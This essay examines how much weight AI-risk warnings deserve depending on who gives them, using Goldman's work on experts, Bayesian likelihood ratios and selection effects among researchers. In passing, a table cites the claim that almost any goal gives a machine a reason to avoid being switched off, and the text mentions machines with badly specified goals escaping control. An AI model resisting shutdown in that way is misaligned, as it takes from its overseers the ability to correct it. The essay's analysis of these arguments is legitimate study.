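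Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's warning, including that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but does not trust him with the remedy. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could help keep the leader in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". He presumably meant this to reassure other companies, but it weakens any claim that he was speaking against his own interest.

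The reaction in China shows that an insider to one audience can be an outsider to another. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. To its readers, Amodei was the head of a company in a rival country, and his standing among American AI researchers gave them no reason to trust him.

### Hinton's charge against Huang

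People who deny the danger can have a stake in the answer too. In an interview that NDTV Profit reported, Hinton said that people like Huang, who see no chance of harm, have "a large financial interest in not slowing down the progress of AI" because Nvidia sells the chips. He also thought Huang faced little political resistance in the United States because Trump listened to Huang and companies feared alienating the president.

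Hinton's accusation is a good reason not to take Huang's word, much as Anthropic's listing is a reason not to take Amodei's. The accusation doesn't show that Huang is wrong, and Hinton conceded in the same interview that his own figure of 10 to 20 per cent was more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

Huang himself claimed there was a 0 per cent chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. That is no more scientific than Hinton's estimate, and he stated it with far more confidence. The two figures also conflict less than they seem to, because Hinton was talking about the next three decades when he gave the same range in 2024. Someone could think extinction very unlikely before 2030 and still accept his figure. To rebut Hinton, Huang would have to explain why the risk stays negligible after 2030.

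### What the public makes of such warnings

Two audience studies suggest that technology executives are not especially persuasive to the public either, though neither study tested AI builders. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on focus groups that a research firm held with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each message as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

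In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering. This fits the view that a real incident persuades more people than an eminent person does.

However, Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Because of these changes, and because the firm did not report how many people took part, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the executives. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to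 convince people of that danger to win support for regulation.

Americans also think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* summarises a 2025 PNAS Nexus paper by Dror Walter and colleagues, who surveyed a national sample of adults. The difference came mainly from doubts about AI scientists' prudence, particularly a belief that AI science was having unintended consequences. Opinions of AI science did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, and they divided less along party lines than opinions of climate science did.

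Low trust of this kind does not necessarily make a warning less believable. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless may readily believe Pachocki when he says no company is ready to keep scaling at full speed, because this confirms what they already suspected. The same person would have less reason to believe him if he said OpenAI could be trusted to decide when to stop.

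## When a messenger's identity is evidence and when it misleads

An AI builder who gives Jakub Pachocki's warning more weight than a philosopher's may have a reason other than prejudice. The soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but many claims about AI rest on private knowledge or judgement. A listener who can't check such a claim has to decide how much to trust the speaker.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) describes a case in which facts about the speaker matter. A driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has good reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

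Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments on each side, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as degrees, their interests and biases, and their past record. AI researchers are also novices on some of the questions a warning raises.

| Claim | Can a machine learning researcher check it? | Whose word adds something |
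|---|---|---|
| Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off | Largely, by following the reasoning | Nobody's in particular |
| AI will soon automate most AI research | Partly, from published results | People who have seen unpublished results |
| Staff at Anthropic privately fear extinction | Only by working there or asking them | Current and recent staff |
| Governments will not react in time | Hardly at all | People who study governments, to a limited extent |

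A researcher would be mistaken to ignore Bostrom on the first claim because he is a philosopher, but could reasonably ignore him on the third for that reason.

### What one warning is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, determines how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real puts the odds at 1 to 19. After a warning, the new odds are:

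odds before the warning × (chance of this warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of this warning if it is not)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A person who would give the same warning in either case has a ratio of 1, so their warning should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Suppose a reluctant insider, who would much rather keep building AI, would speak out with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The warning is five times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it raises the odds of danger from 1:19 to 5:19, or from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent. The table compares this insider with two other people. All the probabilities are invented.

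| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant insider | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 21% | 3% |
| Committed campaigner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% | 1% |
| Insider convinced before joining | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 7% | 3% |

The campaigner may be honest and may know more about the subject than the reluctant insider. But his warning is weak evidence, because he would probably have given it whether or not the risk was real. If he stopped warning, that would be stronger evidence, because he would presumably have a good reason.

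Reluctance makes more difference here than employment. A warning from an insider who was convinced before joining is no stronger as evidence than one from a campaigner, while a warning from an outsider who changed his mind after publicly dismissing the danger could be as strong as one from the reluctant insider. If Coxon was a long-time believer, as Ben Goertzel claimed, he belongs in the bottom row. But the ratio also depends on the claim. Coxon's colleagues could have contradicted a false report about what they believed, so his word on that could still be strong evidence.

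Nobody knows the true probabilities for Coxon, Hinton or anyone else, so listeners can choose figures that suit them. Someone who dislikes Yudkowsky can put the probability that he would warn at 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, and feel justified in ignoring him. But to do the calculation, they must at least state how likely he would be to warn if there were no danger.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) show in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that doubts about a speaker's reliability also limit how much a warning can change a listener's belief. In one of their calculations, a source has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable. Suppose that a reliable speaker always warns when the danger is real and never when it is not, while an unreliable one warns half the time regardless. The chance of a warning is then 0.8 if the danger is real (0.6 plus half of 0.4) and 0.2 if it is not. Because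 a warning is four times as likely when the danger is real, hearing one raises a listener's belief in the danger from 5 per cent to 17 per cent. If listeners cannot inspect the speaker's evidence, describing it as overwhelming won't raise their belief further. The speaker has to show them the evidence or give them a reason to think him more reliable.

### Counting the same warning twice

Each additional warning should raise the odds only if it adds something new. If a warning from one reluctant insider multiplies the odds by 5, warnings from five who reached their conclusions independently would multiply them by 3,125, raising a belief of 5 per cent to more than 99 per cent. If four of the five were only repeating the other's conclusion, the belief should rise to just 21 per cent, the same as after a single warning.

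Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a follower's agreement. Goldman shows that this is also true when a follower adopts the guru's opinions only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right.

A second opinion is worth having if the second person might have caught the first one's mistake. According to Goldman, the second person may either have separate evidence, such as another experiment, or have checked the first person's reasons and found no flaws. Most real cases fall between full independence and repetition. Suppose a second insider, after hearing the first, would join in with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. The second warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead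 of 5, and the two warnings together raise the probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings together are better evidence than one alone, though probably not as good as two independent warnings. Bengio signed the pause letter before Hinton spoke out, so he was not repeating Hinton's public warning. But both men were reacting to the same few language models, after decades in the same field. If those models made AI look closer to human ability than it was, both men could have made the same mistake.

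In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail when followers choose their leader carefully. If a hundred able engineers independently decide that Hinton is the person to trust about AI, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable, even if none of them has examined his latest forecast. It would be weaker evidence than a hundred separate examinations of the forecast.

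Coady agrees with Goldman that simply counting experts is often a bad idea. Goldman points out that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He would not want a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Even so, *Public reception of climate science* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2016) notes that people's trust in climate science communicators can depend on how much consensus they think there is.

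People who said nothing also have to be counted. Suppose that one of five reluctant insiders warns and four stay silent. On the figures in the table, each silence multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.56 (0.5 divided by 0.9), so the warning and the four silences together lower belief in the danger from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. Journalists report the resignation and rarely mention the colleagues who carried on working, so the public may give a single warning too much weight.

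However, when a company discourages its employees from speaking, their silence is much less reassuring. Suppose that confidentiality agreements and worries about pay cut the chance of a warning to 0.05 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. A warning is still five times as likely if the danger is real, but each silence now hardly changes the odds. One warning and four silences would then raise the estimated probability of danger to about 18 per cent.

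### Once the argument has been checked

A chess grandmaster who announces a forced mate in three moves is worth believing because of her rank. After a spectator has played through every reply and found that each leads to mate, her rank no longer matters. A child who had pointed out the same moves would be just as right. In probability theory, the argument "screens off" the speaker:

P(claim | argument and speaker) = P(claim | argument)

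Someone who has fully assessed an argument should hold the same belief whoever gave it. Suppose an AI researcher works through Russell's argument about machines with badly specified goals and decides it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Her belief should rise from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, whether she read the argument under Russell's name or Yudkowsky's.

Her estimate could end up too low or too high. If she treats the argument as just another campaigner's warning because Yudkowsky made it, she stops at 7 per cent. If she hears it from a reluctant insider and multiplies her odds by both 3 for the argument and 5 for his warning, she reaches 44 per cent. This counts the same evidence twice if the argument is his only reason for worrying. If he has also seen unpublished test results, his warning does add evidence, but the factor should be less than 5 if the argument accounts for part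 of his worry.

In practice, checking an argument never makes the speaker's identity completely irrelevant. A researcher who checks it may miss an error, and a knowledgeable speaker is more likely to have heard of evidence against the claim and allowed for it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an online essay, gives an example from the early to mid-2000s, when some writers argued for a "fast take-off", in which AI rapidly goes from modest to overwhelming abilities. The essay contends that very high confidence in this was unreasonable at the time, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slower take-off. Several people became more sympathetic to a slow take-off after others published those arguments. A reader who checked only the earlier arguments could have followed every step and still ended up too confident.

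People do seem to combine the source with the argument, roughly as the theory recommends. In their first experiment, Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students in Wales how convinced someone should be by claims, for example that a drug was safe. Either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and the person making the claim had read about this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Both the evidence and the source affected the ratings, which were especially high when strong evidence came from a good source.

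The second experiment tested whether 120 Cardiff undergraduates would believe that an energy drink worked. The message came from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. It offered test results, praise from athletes, or remarks about the drink's bubbles and name. The source clearly affected students' beliefs only when the message offered praise from athletes. When it offered test results, their beliefs changed by about the same amount with either source.

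That looks like screening off, but the students may have been mistaken, because they could not check the test results and a junk emailer can invent a statistic. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the source. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) reports two further experiments in which people's ratings of claims backed by an expert broadly matched a Bayesian model. None of these experiments tested people whose own group was under criticism. In the experiments by Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, such people rejected outside critics however good the arguments were.

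Listeners who can't follow an argument can still learn something from how experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, a novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He is wary of speed and polish, which well-coached witnesses can acquire without knowing much. An outsider can therefore earn credibility during a debate. Yudkowsky has no degree in machine learning, but a researcher who sees him respond to specialists' objections has a reason to raise her opinion of him if he answers them well, or to lower it if he evades them.

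### The authority of the deep learning pioneers

Listeners often give more weight to what Hinton, Bengio and LeCun say about AI risk than to what other researchers say, because deep learning rests on their work. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, examines whether this extra weight is justified. A friend of its author was unconvinced by the case for AI risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023.

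The essay's main point in the pioneers' favour is that they bet on neural networks early and kept working on them through a long period of little progress. The case against them is that they may have been right for the wrong reason. They wanted to imitate the brain, but neural networks probably succeed for mathematical reasons that nobody understood well at the time. A commenter replied that the brain may work for the same mathematical reasons, in which case imitating it was a good approach.

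The essay also notes that the three had together published only one major paper in the previous five years and, like nearly everyone else, had not foreseen how fast AI would improve in that time. It concludes that they deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any one expert deserves less weight on this question than on most other questions, which implies that the friend changed his mind too much.

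This seems about right. The essay uses similar reasoning to discount Judea Pearl, who is worried about AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not, because their approaches to AI achieved less than deep learning. But that is a poor reason to prefer Hinton's view on whether people could control a machine with the wrong goals, because Pearl or a philosopher might have thought about that question just as carefully.

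The three men's records also can't settle whether the warning is right, because LeCun has the same record and rejects it. Anyone who cites Hinton's Turing Award as a reason to worry has to explain why LeCun's award shouldn't reduce that worry.

A better test would be their record on forecasts about AI's effects. Goldman explains how novices can use such a record, using the example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can assess the prediction today, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. A correct forecast of extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to confirm it. People can check only smaller, earlier predictions, such as Hinton's premature one about medical scans or his 2026 forecast of a "Chernobyl" within about a year.

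In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the experts' disagreement is a bad sign. Specialists in a mature field do not usually disagree so widely about how a machine will behave. They write that immaturity used to make a technology safer, because physicists still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not build a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work inside.

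Their argument supports caution and a wide range of estimates, but not the near-certainty in their book's title, because a field that understands its machines poorly could be wrong in either direction. They concede that disagreement does not establish their thesis, and they advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

The same page puts Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 50 per cent, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent he usually gives in public. He may lower his public figure to take account of colleagues who are less worried. If so, anyone who averages that figure with LeCun's counts LeCun's doubts twice. To combine experts' opinions properly, a listener needs the estimate each expert would have given before hearing the others.

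### Who chooses to build AI

Polling the whole field avoids relying on a few famous people, but the field is self-selected, because people who think AI may kill everyone have a reason not to build it.

Imagine 1,000 graduates who could become AI researchers, 300 of whom are seriously worried about extinction. If half of the worried ones and nine-tenths of the others take jobs in the field, it gains 150 worried researchers and 630 unworried ones. A survey of the field would find 19 per cent of researchers worried, compared with 30 per cent of the equally able people who might have joined. Worry can also lead people to leave later in their careers. When Robert O'Callahan left Google because he thought AI was advancing too fast, the remaining staff became slightly less worried on average without anyone changing their mind.

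The filter can also work in the opposite direction. People who expect little from AI may not enter the field, which leaves a larger share of people who think it will be powerful. Some worried people join to make AI safer, and Anthropic in particular attracts them, so fear of extinction may be more common there than among AI researchers generally. Researchers who specialise in AI safety are selected for this worry even more strongly, since few people devote a career to a danger they consider imaginary. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, though most philosophers do not. Few people would treat the specialists' majority as strong evidence that God exists.

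Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's financial interest, partly because outsiders find it harder to detect. If everyone in a discipline has the same bias, asking for a second opinion doesn't help. He also warns that researchers who compete for money and recognition may habitually overstate their evidence. That could apply to AI safety researchers who need grants and to companies that need investors.

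Individual interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that money distorted the results, but it is still a good reason to be careful with a favourable study from a company.

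If a campaigner's warning deserves less weight because he would have given it in any case, the same applies to a builder's reassurance. Suppose that an AI executive would call the danger negligible with probability 0.95 if it were negligible, and 0.8 if it were real. Someone who put the chance of real danger at 5 per cent should lower it only to about 4 per cent after hearing him say so. A researcher who dismisses Yudkowsky's warnings on these grounds should give equally little weight to Jensen Huang's reassurances.

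### Why busy researchers ignore outsiders

AI researchers can't examine every argument that strangers send them, and credentials are a quick way to choose which to check. Suppose a researcher receives 1,000 warnings over her career, 10 of which are sound, and each takes an hour to check. If she checks only those from people with recognised credentials, she might see 8 of the 10 sound warnings and 50 of the other 990, which would take her 58 hours instead of 1,000.

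This is a good defence of ignoring most outsiders, and it doesn't require her to think badly of any of them. But her rule saves 942 hours and misses two sound warnings, so it is worthwhile only if missing one is less bad than losing about 470 hours of her time. Missing a flaw in a minor program would probably be less bad than that. A warning that AI will kill everyone would be worth far more of her time, even if there were only a small chance that it was sound.

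High stakes justify spending an hour reading a warning, though they don't justify believing it. A researcher might object that anyone could then take up her time by predicting the end of the world, but she need not repeat the hour for each new messenger. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell share the same core argument, so if she has examined Russell's version carefully, she doesn't need to examine the other two unless they add something. The field could also share the work by asking a few sceptical researchers to examine the argument and publish the step at which they think it fails.

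Credentials are also least useful when the experts share a blind spot. If researchers tend to learn the same methods and overlook the same problems, the sound warnings she misses will include the ones her colleagues are least likely to think of themselves.
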